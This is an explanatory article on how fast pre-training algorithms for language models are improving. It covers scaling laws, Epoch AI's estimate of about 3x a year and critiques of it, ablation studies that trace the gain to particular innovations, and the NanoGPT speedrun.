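# How fast pre-training algorithms are improving, and how far the leading AI laboratories differ

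## What a rate of pre-training progress measures

Pre-training is the first and largest stage in building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of documents and code. It takes a great deal of computation, but researchers keep finding ways to reach the same result with less. They call this trend algorithmic progress and usually state it as a yearly factor. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by researchers at Epoch AI, estimated that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of about 3 a year between 2012 and 2023. Researchers' answers to whether the rate is higher now, and whether it differs between leading laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic, depend partly on the evidence and partly on what they take the rate to measure. Several quantities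 are called algorithmic progress, and some change much faster than others.

### How a model is pre-trained

Before training begins, developers cut the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model is a long formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start at random values. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that did come next, adjusts each parameter slightly to make that token more probable, and moves on to the next batch of text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens in this way (*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, 2022).

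A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, measured in FLOP (one FLOP is one operation). *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates that each token takes about two operations per parameter when the model makes its prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more when the program works out the corrections. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training compute was 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

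Training compute is measured in operations, so a cheaper chip lowers the cost of training without changing the compute. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) therefore distinguishes cost from compute. In its example, the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Cheaper hardware caused part of that fall, and only the rest is algorithmic progress.

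Post-training is everything that developers do to the model after pre-training. It consists of fine-tuning on smaller, curated sets of examples and reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes pre-training GPT-4 to predict the next token, then post-training it with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

### Loss and the scaling law

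The standard measure of pre-training performance is the loss, also known as cross-entropy or log-perplexity. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each next token in a test text, averaged over all the tokens. A lower loss is better. A loss of 2 means that the model gave the right token a probability of about 13.5% on (geometric) average, and a model that always gave the right token a probability of 100% would have a loss of 0. The test text has to be new to the model, so Kaplan and colleagues set aside some 660 million of their 23 billion tokens for testing. The loss also depends on how the developers divide the text into tokens, since longer tokens are harder to predict. Two laboratories' losses are therefore comparable only on the same text, and only after an adjustment if their tokens differ.

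As training compute grows, loss falls along a smooth curve, which researchers describe with a formula known as a scaling law:

L = E + B·C^(−α)

Here L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the irreducible loss, which no model can go below. B is the gap between L and E at one unit of compute, and α sets how quickly the gap shrinks as compute grows.

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a longer version with separate terms for the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D. It is L = E + P·N^(−p) + Q·D^(−q), with some letters changed here to avoid a clash. A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a bigger model or use more data, and some split between the two gives the lowest loss. Under the best split, both terms shrink as the same power of compute, so they merge into the single term B·C^(−α), where α = pq/(p + q). *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal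 Scaling* (2025) sets out the algebra. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated p as 0.339 and q as 0.285, which gives an α of about 0.155.

That exponent is small, so ten times the compute removes only about 30% of the loss above the floor, and removing half of it takes nearly 90 times the compute. The curve is still regular enough to use for planning. OpenAI fitted the same kind of formula to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and used it to predict GPT-4's final loss on the company's internal code with high accuracy. But the formula only describes experiments over the range they covered. Slopes differ from one regime to another, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the law as a local empirical model and not a universal theorem.

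The floor exists because text is partly unpredictable. No amount of training can teach a model which name a novelist will pick for the next character. Researchers estimate E along with the fit's other parameters rather than observing it directly, and their estimates differ. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated it at 1.69. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reports 1.89 in an appendix, from a fit that includes five outlying runs.

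This seemingly minor gap has a large effect when one converts loss into compute. Reducing loss from 2.00 to 1.95 is equivalent to using a little over three times the compute under the original constants, but about 22 times under the refitted ones. Any estimate that converts a difference in loss into a multiple of compute has this problem, which worsens as models approach the floor. It is safer to find runs of the old and new methods that reach the same loss and compare their compute directly.

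### Turning a better method into a number

The compute-equivalent gain is based on that comparison. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) devised their version for post-training techniques in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, but the same method works for pre-training. Researchers train one model with the old method and another with the new method, each on an amount of compute C. The new model presumably performs better, so they estimate C′, the compute the old method would have needed to match it. The gain is C′ divided by C.

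If a new method needs 1 unit of compute to reach a loss that took the old method 3 units, its compute-equivalent gain is 3. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the accumulated gains, so a 10-unit run with the new method has an effective compute of 30 old units. In the scaling law, 3C replaces C. If a further improvement has a gain of 2, a 10-unit run that uses both has an effective compute of 60 old units.

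The example assumes that a gain of 3 at 1 unit is still a gain of 3 at 10 units. That holds if the new method shifts the whole curve sideways. If the method changes α, the gain varies with the size of the run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that some of the most important historical gains varied this way.

Algorithmic progress is the factor r by which the compute needed to reach a fixed performance falls in a year. Writers report it as r itself, as the number of months it takes for the compute needed to halve, which is 12 × log 2 / log r, or as orders of magnitude (powers of ten) per year, which is log₁₀ r.

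| Factor a year | Halving time | Orders of magnitude a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 12 months | 0.30 |
| 3× | 7.6 months | 0.48 |
| 5× | 5.2 months | 0.70 |
| 10× | 3.6 months | 1.00 |
| 20× | 2.8 months | 1.30 |
| 60× | 2.0 months | 1.78 |

The choice of unit can hide both agreement and disagreement between estimates. Epoch AI's *direct approach interactive model*, a forecasting tool, puts progress in computer vision at 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, while Ho and colleagues cite the same underlying study for a halving every nine months. Both are about 2.5× a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), derives 16× a year from its data by one way of averaging and 60× by another. The gap looks small when expressed as halving times of roughly three months and two months, but over two years it is the difference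 between 256× and 3,600×.

Calculating a rate from a gain also requires a baseline and a period. In September 2026 the company Magic claimed in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* that its recipe was more than ten times as compute-efficient as those of the leading open-weight base models (pre-trained models whose parameters anyone can download). This compares Magic with other developers, not with Magic's own recipe a year earlier, so it doesn't give Magic's yearly rate of improvement. At 3× a year, a tenfold gain takes slightly more than two years. A developer that started behind its rivals could improve much faster each year than one that started ahead and still have the worse recipe.

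### Quantities that share the name

Ho and colleagues measured pre-training only. Many other estimates use finished products' scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), which also reflect post-training. Most of the post-training techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, typically for less than 1% of the original training cost. The researchers warn that such gains are often narrow, so a gain equivalent to five times the compute on one benchmark need not be as useful overall as five times the compute. An estimate that credits these gains to pre-training will still be too high. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) raises a broader problem with the definition itself, since "level of performance" has no meaning until somebody picks a test.

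Frontier progress and catch-up progress are harder to distinguish, because both fit the definition of algorithmic progress. Catch-up progress is the fall over time in the least compute needed to train a model that matches a capability some model already has. Frontier progress is the efficiency gain in training the most capable models of the day, whose developers have no better model to copy.

Distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is the clearest reason that catch-up and frontier rates differ. Anson Ho, in a February 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI, gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, on 3% of the compute. By the catch-up measure, that is a gain of more than thirtyfold. But the 3% leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, and the technique would not have helped anyone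 build the first BERT. Ho explains in a footnote that if the largest run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce that run's capabilities, but does not give anyone using 10²⁵ FLOP access to greater ones. A catch-up rate of 20× or 60× a year is therefore compatible with a frontier rate of 3×.

Falling prices for users mostly reflect the cost of running a model, which is separate from the cost of training it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three published rates, with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. Two concern training and the third concerns the efficiency of running models, so the three are not independent confirmation of one number. The essay attributes the third mostly to the distillation of large models into smaller "mini" versions.

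The cost of running a model also distorts training comparisons. Developers often train a small model on far more data than would minimise loss for the training budget, because a small model is cheaper to serve. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the familiar ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter is optimal only for training loss at a fixed training budget. A model trained far above that ratio has used more compute than it needed to reach its loss, so using it as the baseline overstates the gain from a new method. Comparisons with open-weight models, including Magic's comparison, are exposed to this error.

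Measured progress also includes improvements in data. Cleaner or better-chosen text lets a model reach the same loss or benchmark score with less compute, just as a better algorithm does. Ho and colleagues say that their method cannot separate the two, so their figure covers both. Epoch AI's current page on the subject, *AI software progress*, counts algorithms, data quality and training techniques together. Ho now suspects that data account for most of the gains and that "algorithmic progress" is a misnomer. The distinction hardly matters for estimating how much compute a given capability requires, but it matters a good deal for comparing laboratories, because one may lead thanks to a purchased or painstakingly filtered dataset even if its training methods are no better than its rivals'.

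The rate of algorithmic progress matters because it multiplies the growth in compute. Pilz and colleagues cite a doubling of the compute used in the largest training runs about every six months since 2010, or 4× a year. With algorithmic progress at 3× a year, effective compute grows 12× a year, and at 10× it grows 40×. They distinguish two consequences: a developer with a fixed budget gets a better model each year, and developers with smaller budgets become able to reach a given level of performance. For the leading laboratories, frontier progress determines how fast capabilities rise, while catch-up progress determines how soon others can reproduce them. A model that takes 27 units of compute today would take 1 unit in three years if catch-up progress is 3× a year, and in less than a year and a half if it is 10×. But smaller developers gain from a new method only once they know it, and Pilz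 and colleagues expect large developers to keep some of their advances secret.

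## Where the figure of 3x a year comes from

The figure of 3x a year is a statistical estimate from published results. Ho and colleagues collected the scores of more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law to them, with the calendar year as an extra variable. If a 2022 model predicts text better than a 2016 model of the same size trained on the same amount of data, something other than scale must have improved. The researchers released a preprint in March 2024 and a revised version at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS later that year. They estimated a halving time of about 8 months in both versions, which is close to 3x a year, but the error range is much wider in the revised one.

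### The data

Comparing a model from 2013 with one from 2022 requires a test that researchers used throughout the period. Ho and colleagues chose the text collections Penn Treebank, WikiText-2 and WikiText-103. The two WikiText collections consist of Wikipedia articles and share a test set. Papers usually report performance on these collections as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

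The researchers drew on 226 papers, found about 410 models with a reported perplexity, and tested 25 models themselves. The method needs each model's perplexity, publication date, parameter count and training dataset size, which were all available for only 231 models. The researchers then removed about 50 of these by keeping at most three models from any one paper, because including many near-identical models would make the estimate look more certain than it is. They also left out distilled models, so distillation does not inflate their rate as it does many catch-up estimates.

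### The equation

The starting point is Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, L = E + P·N^(−p) + Q·D^(−q). Ho and colleagues assume that a year of better algorithms has the same effect as enlarging the model and the dataset by fixed percentages. A model with N parameters, built t years after some reference year, then performs like an older model with N·e^(gt) parameters. These are its effective parameters. Likewise, D tokens are worth D·e^(ht) of the older tokens, which is the effective data. Putting both into the scaling law gives:

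L = E + P·N^(−p)·e^(−pgt) + Q·D^(−q)·e^(−qht)

Fitting this equation to the data gives p and q, which describe how loss responds to scale, and the products pg and qh, which describe the yearly rate at which each term shrinks at a fixed scale. Dividing pg by p gives g, and dividing qh by q gives h. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so the two growth rates add. Effective compute therefore grows by a factor of e^(g+h) a year, and the compute needed to reach a fixed loss halves every ln 2 / (g + h) years.

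The central values in Ho and colleagues' preprint are 0.068 for p, 0.004 for pg, 0.040 for q and 0.036 for qh, so g is about 0.06 and h is 0.90. Their sum is 0.96, which gives a halving time of 0.72 years, or 8.7 months. The researchers report 8.4 months because they refitted the equation to 100 random resamples of the data and took the median.

In this example, nearly all the progress comes from using data more efficiently and almost none from using parameters more efficiently, but this split is unreliable. In the preprint, the combined yearly rate is significantly different from zero, but neither term is on its own, because the fit can raise one and lower the other with little effect on the predictions. Anson Ho, the preprint's first author, writes in his February 2026 Epoch AI newsletter, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes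 moved most of the gain from data to parameters, while the total stayed much more stable.

The researchers chose this equation from 15 variants, each tried with six strengths of a penalty that discourages large constants. They tested all 90 combinations by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the rest. Their preferred variant has separate constants P and Q for each benchmark but the same rate of progress on all three, and it explains about 91% of the variation in the losses of the left-out models. Equations with no yearly progress made squared errors about a third larger. This is fairly good evidence that methods improved, but how fast they improved is much harder to estimate.

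### What the fit gives

In the NeurIPS version, the preferred equation gives a halving time of 6.1 months, or 3.9x a year. The familiar figure comes from pooling the results of 13 variants, which gives 7.5 months, or 3.0x a year.

Ho and colleagues also asked how much of the improvement came from algorithms and how much from scale. The factors interact, so the researchers used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among causes that act together. They took the changes that lead from an older model to a newer one (more parameters, more data, more efficient use of each), added them in every possible order, and averaged how much each change lowered the predicted perplexity. By this method, more parameters account for 50% of the improvement between a 2012 recurrent network, an older design that reads text one token at a time, and OpenAI's GPT-3. More data accounts for 26%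 and algorithms for 24%. Between a 2018 model and GPT-2, released a year later, algorithms account for only 5%. The researchers summarise the results as 60–95% for scale and 5–40% for algorithms, although the final version of the paper gives algorithms 44% for one pair of early models.

The share for algorithms is smaller among later models, but this is not evidence that algorithmic progress slowed. The equation assumes a constant rate of progress, so the share falls when developers scale up faster, as they did from about 2018. Over 2014–2023, the researchers compare a gain of about 22,000x from algorithms with roughly millionfold growth in training compute.

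They separately estimated the gain from the transformer, the 2017 network design that nearly all large language models now use. They added to the equation a factor that multiplies the loss of every transformer in the dataset. The fitted factor lowers the loss by only 5.4%, but matching that reduction with older designs would take 9.6 times the compute (90% interval 4.3x to 34.5x), which is nearly two years of progress at the average rate. The range of 3x to 46x in the paper's conclusions is left over from the preprint, where the median was 7.2x.

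Their estimate for another advance changed more. Hoffmann and colleagues had shown that developers were making models too large for the amount of data they used. The preprint estimated the gain from correcting this at 1.75x to 4x, depending on the size of the run, and the final version lowered the estimate to 1.25x to 1.6x. Epoch AI's summary of the study, which equates the advance with 8 to 16 months of progress, reflects the earlier figures.

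### Why the interval widened

The preprint's abstract gives a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months, or about 1.8x to 5.3x a year. The NeurIPS abstract gives a 90% interval of around 2 to 22 months, or about 1.5x to 64x a year. A 90% interval is narrower than a 95% interval for the same estimate, so the uncertainty grew by more than the difference between these two ranges.

Most of the change lies in which result the abstract reports. The interval of 5 to 14 months belongs to the preferred equation alone, and it is only right if that equation is right. The interval of 2 to 22 months comes from the pooled estimate, so it also reflects doubt about which equation to use. The preprint had a pooled estimate too, but not in the abstract, and its interval was already 1.5 to 17.6 months. A footnote in the NeurIPS version sets the old and new results side by side, apparently all at the 95% level:

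| Estimate | Preprint | NeurIPS version |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred equation, halving time | 8.4 months (4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 months (2.4 to 14.8) |
| The same as a yearly factor | 2.7× (1.8× to 6.3×) | 3.9× (1.8× to 32×) |
| Pooled equations, halving time | 7.8 months (1.5 to 17.6) | 7.5 months (0.9 to 24.6) |
| The same as a yearly factor | 2.9× (1.6× to 256×) | 3.0× (1.4× to about 10,000×) |

Two revisions explain the remaining differences. Ho and colleagues rechecked their data and corrected errors, which shortened the preferred equation's halving time and widened its interval. They also changed how they pooled the results. The preprint combined the ten best-predicting pairs of equation and penalty, several of which could share an equation. The final version uses each equation once, so weaker equations also contribute.

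The top of the range, 64x a year, is not a credible estimate. It also depends on rounding, since the unrounded lower bound on the halving time, 1.7 months, would give 133x a year. Ho and colleagues write that they are sceptical of such short halving times and report them for transparency. The lower end, about 1.5x a year, is more plausible.

The central estimate also depends on whether D counts a dataset once or counts every pass through it. Many of the older models went through the same small dataset dozens or even hundreds of times, and the right choice is not obvious. The main analysis counts the dataset once. Counting every pass cuts the halving time to 3.0 months, or 16x a year. If one also assumes a single pass wherever a paper doesn't give the number, the interval becomes so wide that it includes no progress. The researchers object, reasonably, that a model learns less from each repetition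 of the same text. Allowing for that gives a halving time of 3.4 or 5.8 months, depending on how one treats the missing numbers.

A more direct check suggests a slower rate. Ho and colleagues took later models that roughly matched the loss of Megatron-LM, a large model from 2019, and measured how the compute used to train them fell over time. That compute halved every 11.7 months, a gain of 2.0x a year. With ALiBi as the reference model, it halved every 16.6 months, or about 1.7x a year. They don't rely on this method, because each trend rests on a handful of models and the result in the preprint varied by a factor of 2.5 with the choice of reference. Still, the method needs no fitted scaling law, and both results in the final version are below 3x.

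### Weaknesses in the design

The researchers estimate that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%. Some differences in how people train and test models can change it by as much or more. Splitting text into fragments of words rather than whole words can lower perplexity by about 30% with no other change to the model. Cleaning up the formatting of WikiText-103 lowered it by about 10% in one case. In a re-creation of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion parameters, just adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data cut perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59. This 32% reduction equals nearly four years of progress at the researchers' estimated rate.

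If such differences are spread evenly over the years, they only add noise, but some practices drifted in one direction, which biases the estimated rate. Ho and colleagues accept that the switch to word fragments may exaggerate the improvement around the time of the first GPT models. They also calculate that the yearly reduction in loss from growing context length, the amount of preceding text a model can use, may have been 10–60% as large as the reduction from algorithmic progress. Whether longer context counts as algorithmic progress is a matter of definition.

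The models also differ in how much of the benchmark they were trained on. About 85% were trained on its training portion but not its test portion, and most of the rest were trained on both, which should inflate their scores. The researchers got a halving time of 5.7 months when they refitted the equation to the 85% alone, and 5.5 months when they added a term for each model's vocabulary size. Both are close to the 6.1 months from the preferred equation, so neither problem seems to explain the result, although these checks can't rule out a bias that all the models share.

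The dataset contains few models as large as those that matter most today. Of the models with known training compute, about 80% used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP. The top of that range is less than a fiftieth of what Chinchilla used in 2022. Applying the rate to the largest runs of 2023 or later assumes that improvements help them as much as they help much smaller models. Ho and colleagues tested equations in which the exponents p and q change with time, which would allow gains to depend on scale. They found the effect negligible, but with so few large models, their data were poorly suited to detecting it.

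Predicting Wikipedia articles is also a narrow test of a language model. The choice made sense for a study that had to go back to 2012, but a method that helps a model write code or solve mathematical problems counts only to the extent that it also improves the prediction of encyclopaedia prose. Ho notes that developers now train on carefully processed and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about. Much of the benefit would probably not show up in WikiText results.

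The most serious objection is that newer models tend both to be bigger and to use better methods. The equation has to divide the improvement between the two, and the result depends heavily on its estimate of how strongly loss responds to scale. If the fitted exponents are too small, extra data and parameters get too little credit and time gets too much. The fitted exponents are small. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) points out that controlled experiments put q at about 0.37, whereas the preprint's fit puts it at about 0.04. The rate of data-efficiency progress is qh divided by q, so a q that is nine times too small makes the rate nine times too high.

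Whitfill also suggests a reason for the error. The equation assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms in any given year. He finds this hard to believe, because it would mean that Anthropic's algorithms can't be better than xAI's. Developers also choose how much data and compute to use partly based on how good their algorithms are. If those with better algorithms also use more data, the equation attributes some of the algorithms' effect to the data and underestimates progress. If better algorithms let a developer succeed with less data, the equation overestimates progress. Whitfill simulated both cases using the study's actual dataset sizes and dates and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between data and algorithm quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. He cautions that these estimates depend on how much he assumed developers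 differ.

The factor of nine divides the exponential growth rate, so it would reduce 3x a year to about 1.13x. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate and notes that the two values of q could differ for many other reasons. With Hoffmann and colleagues' original value of 0.285, the factor would be about seven. Ho and colleagues had noticed the mismatch and attributed it to the range of their data, because the competing scaling laws have similar slopes between roughly 10¹⁹ and 10²² FLOP. They also considered whether setting the irreducible loss to zero was the cause, and found similar exponents when they fitted it instead. However, the fitted value for WikiText-103 was still about zero, while Hoffmann and colleagues estimated 1.69 on their own data, so the check is weaker than it seems.

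A rate as low as 1.13x is hard to reconcile with the direct comparisons, which gave 1.7x to 2x a year without using any fitted exponent. But the objection does make the estimate much less precise, and Ho has since called it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He also mentions that Whitfill found a bug in the study's code, though it changed the numbers very little.

### Single years, and the years after 2023

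Ho and colleagues were cautious about extending the rate even within the period they studied. The 22,000x gain comes from compounding a halving time of 7.5 months over nine years. They did not see a gain of even 10,000x anywhere in the dataset. This is unsurprising, since nobody trained very large models with the methods of 2014, but it means that no pair of models confirms the total. They also expected some improvements to fade as models grow and others to appear only at large scale, and wrote that the study offers no compelling evidence that modern methods would let a tiny model match a huge one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* later tested important innovations one by one in small models and found that they accounted for less than 10x of the 22,000x.

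The study does not measure the rate in any single year either, because its equation has one rate for the whole period. Very different histories would produce the same average. If the transformer's 9.6x had arrived within one year, for example, the other eight years would need only 2.6x each to reach 22,000x. The researchers tested for a lasting change of pace by letting the rate differ before and after a cutoff, which they placed in each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was slightly faster after every cutoff and markedly faster after the start of 2017, but they didn't consider this strong evidence of a speed-up, and they warned that they had too little data to detect a modest one. The test could easily have missed a rise from 2x to 4x a year over the period.

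Writers nevertheless quote the figure as a current rate. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025), for instance, says that effective compute is increasing 3x each year. But the newest models in the data date from 2023, and Epoch AI wrote when the study came out that it was unclear whether similar rates would continue. The researchers thought the rate might fall because the easiest improvements may be gone, or rise because many more people and much more money have gone into finding new ones. Later estimates such as MIRI's, which measures catch-up progress and includes post-training, are higher but do not show that the rate has risen since.

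## What controlled experiments show

Controlled experiments can separate the effect of better methods from that of greater scale, which is hard to do with published results. Researchers train two models on the same data, changing one thing between them, and compare how much compute each needs to reach the same loss. These experiments are expensive, so most use models far smaller than those of the leading laboratories. Applying their results to frontier models therefore requires extrapolation.

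In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (November 2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, try to trace Ho and colleagues' 22,000x gain to particular innovations. They argue that most of the gain appears only in large training runs.

### Removing innovations one at a time

In an ablation, researchers swap one component of a working system for an older one and measure how much worse the system gets. Gundlach and colleagues started from a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, nearly 20,000 times smaller than Chinchilla, and trained each version on 20 tokens per parameter. For each version, they tried three or more learning rates, which set how far the parameters move at each step. They then compared how much compute the versions needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach.

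| Component | Change from older to newer | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Activation function (a simple non-linear step inside each layer) | GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17× |
| Encoding of each token's position | Sinusoidal to rotary | 1.44× |
| Place of normalisation (which keeps signals at a steady size) | After each layer to before it | 1.87× |
| Type of normalisation | LayerNorm to RMSNorm | 1.09× |
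| Learning-rate schedule | Older schedules to cosine decay | Under 1.05× |
| Optimizer (the rule for correcting the parameters) | SGD to AdamW | 1.67× or 1.87× |

The paper gives both values for the optimizer in different places. Even this gain depends on giving the older method, SGD, favorable settings. SGD performed very badly with large batches of text, so the researchers had to use small ones.

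Multiplying the individual gains overstates their combined effect. When the researchers put back four old components together (the activation function, normalisation, position encoding and schedule), the efficiency loss predicted from the individual results was 3.43x. The measured loss was 1.33x, or 2.7x based on individual training runs instead of fitted curves. The researchers attribute the gap to old components working worse in a modern model than they did among the components of their own time. Papers that introduce a method also tend to report larger gains than later papers that use it as a baseline. Multiplying published gains therefore overestimates the rate of progress.

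Moving from a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the leading kind of recurrent network before the transformer, to the modern transformer gave a total gain of 6.28x. This result is the basis for the finding that the ablations explain less than 10x of the 22,000x.

Some innovations are hard to test in such small models, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates for them from other papers. They put the gain at 2x or less for the mixture-of-experts design, which divides parts of the network into many "experts" and sends each token through only a few. Another such innovation is the way developers cut text into tokens, where a poor choice can raise the compute needed for training by 68%. They estimate that innovations outside their ablations add less than another 10x, for a total below 100x. Even a 100x gain over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023 would average only about 1.5x a year.

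This comparison understates the gap. Gundlach and colleagues treat 22,000x as the gain from 2012 to 2023, but that figure covers only nine years. At the same rate, the gain over eleven years would be nearly 200,000x.

### Gains that grow with the size of the run

Gundlach and colleagues next trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, up to about 29 million parameters for the transformers, and fitted a scaling law to each design. The transformer was 6.28x more efficient than the LSTM at a loss of 5.3 and 26x more efficient at a loss of 4.4, which takes more compute to reach. After subtracting an irreducible loss of 1.9, they found a scaling exponent of 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The transformer is a scale-dependent improvement, meaning that its compute-equivalent gain grows with the size of the training run.

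A small difference in exponents is enough to produce this effect. Suppose an old and a new method reach the same loss with one unit of compute each, and the new method's exponent is 1.1 times the old one's. If we ignore the irreducible loss, the old method's loss at C units is proportional to C^(−α) and the new method's to C^(−1.1α). The old method needs C^1.1 units to match the new method's loss at C units, so the gain is C^1.1 divided by C, or C^0.1.

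| Size of the run, in units | Gain from the new method |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 100 | 1.6× |
| 10,000 | 2.5× |
| 1,000,000 | 4.0× |
| 100,000,000 | 6.3× |

A researcher who tested the new method only at one unit of compute would see no benefit and might drop it. If a developer's largest run grows 4.5x a year, the gain from this method grows about 1.16x a year (4.5^0.1), even without new ideas. The difference between transformers and LSTMs is much larger. The ratio of their exponents is about 1.39, so every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4.

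Most of the other innovations had little effect on the exponent. A transformer with the four old components had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's 0.093, and changing the optimizer from SGD to AdamW also made little difference.

Gundlach and colleagues found one other strongly scale-dependent change, the rebalancing of model size and data after Hoffmann and colleagues' study. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended increasing model size in proportion to C^0.73, where C is training compute, which leaves relatively little compute for extra data. Gundlach and colleagues trained no models to measure this gain. They assumed that Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law was correct and calculated how much compute a developer would waste by following the earlier advice. The waste first shrinks as runs grow and then increases, reaching nearly 10x at 2 × 10²³ FLOP, far more than Ho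 and colleagues' 1.25x to 1.6x. The calculation assumes a developer who would have followed the old formula at every scale, so it probably overstates what real developers gained.

At 2 × 10²³ FLOP, which the researchers take as the compute frontier of 2025, the total gain over an LSTM is 21,400x. The change from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 846x and the rebalancing for nearly 10x. Because gains multiply, the researchers calculate shares on a logarithmic scale, where these two changes make up 91% of the total. For 2023 the total is 6,930x, or 2.23x a year since 2012, with 89% from scale-dependent changes. They suggest that better data, better tokenizers and many small innovations could explain the remaining 3.2x between the 2023 total and 22,000x. Their compute frontier follows the trend among notable models and is well below the largest runs. In 2022, Chinchilla had already used almost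 three times the compute they assume for 2025.

These totals depend on a very long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments used roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, a millionth of the compute at which the researchers estimate the 2025 gain. Their sensitivity analysis starts from a lower total of 3,360x for 2023 and changes the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction. If they hold the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranges from 485x to 35,860x. This is equivalent to a range of about 1.8x to 2.6x per year, so the yearly rate is less uncertain than the total.

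The LSTMs may also have been tuned less well at larger sizes, which would make their fitted exponent too low and overstate the transformer's advantage. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, and the transformer exponent here agrees with other studies, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on scaling LSTMs. They did test a two-layer LSTM, which performed worse than their one-layer version at every scale.

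### What this means for a yearly rate

If some improvements depend on scale, a yearly rate of progress reflects both new ideas and larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the total gain rose from 6,930x in 2023 to 21,400x in 2025, or about 1.76x a year. Their study covers no innovation later than 2023, so the whole increase comes from applying the same methods to larger runs.

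The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. If a developer trains a modern mixture-of-experts model every year, each with more compute than the last, the models' efficiency gain over LSTMs grows every year. But under the researchers' fixed estimate for mixture-of-experts designs, their gain over ordinary transformers stays at 2x, which counts as no progress from year to year.

An estimate of 3x a year is probably too high for small training runs. Interpolating between Gundlach and colleagues' results gives a total gain of about 155x from 2012 to 2023 at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, or 1.6x a year.

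The 3x figure could be too low or too high for the frontier. It comes mostly from small models, and scale-dependent improvements should help today's largest runs more. However, a laboratory that already used transformers last year gains nothing from their advantage over LSTMs when it compares this year's recipe with last year's at equal compute. Its rate of improvement depends entirely on what it has discovered or adopted since, so the historical average could easily be too high for it.

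### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest that began in 2024, tracks more recent small-scale progress. Contestants try to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. The model must reach a loss of 3.28 on held-out text from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages, and may use no more than about 124 million parameters for each token. The target comes from AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's replication of the smallest version of GPT-2. A separate track uses a baseline with 350 million parameters. Each record comes with its code, training curve and time, so anyone can see how much time each change saved.

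Training time can fall because a run needs fewer operations or because the chips carry out operations faster, and only the first counts as algorithmic progress. One can separate the two by estimating the tokens and FLOP that each record used and comparing the fall in FLOP with the fall in time. These estimates are approximate, because AI tools helped to make them from the contest's logs, but they clearly show that faster execution contributed only about 1.1x over the whole contest. Nearly all the rest of the speedup came from using fewer operations.

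Karpathy's 2024 baseline was already highly optimised, so contestants had little to gain from faster code, but it may have mattered more before then. Training the largest GPT-2 model cost roughly $43,000 to $50,000 in 2019, and Karpathy reproduced it in 2024 for $672. Cheaper hardware explains about 10x of the difference and fewer operations about 3x, which leaves a little over 2x for better use of the chips. That last figure is very uncertain, because the estimates of GPT-2's original cost and training could be off several-fold.

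Overall, the compute needed to reach the target has fallen by roughly 30x. Spread over the seven years from GPT-2's release in 2019 to 2026, that is about 1.6x a year. The contest itself has run for only about two years, and 30x over two years would be more than 5x a year. Counting from 2019 is reasonable to the extent that Karpathy's baseline represents that year's methods and contestants were adding techniques that others had developed since. The 1.6x figure does not measure the pace of discovery during the contest.

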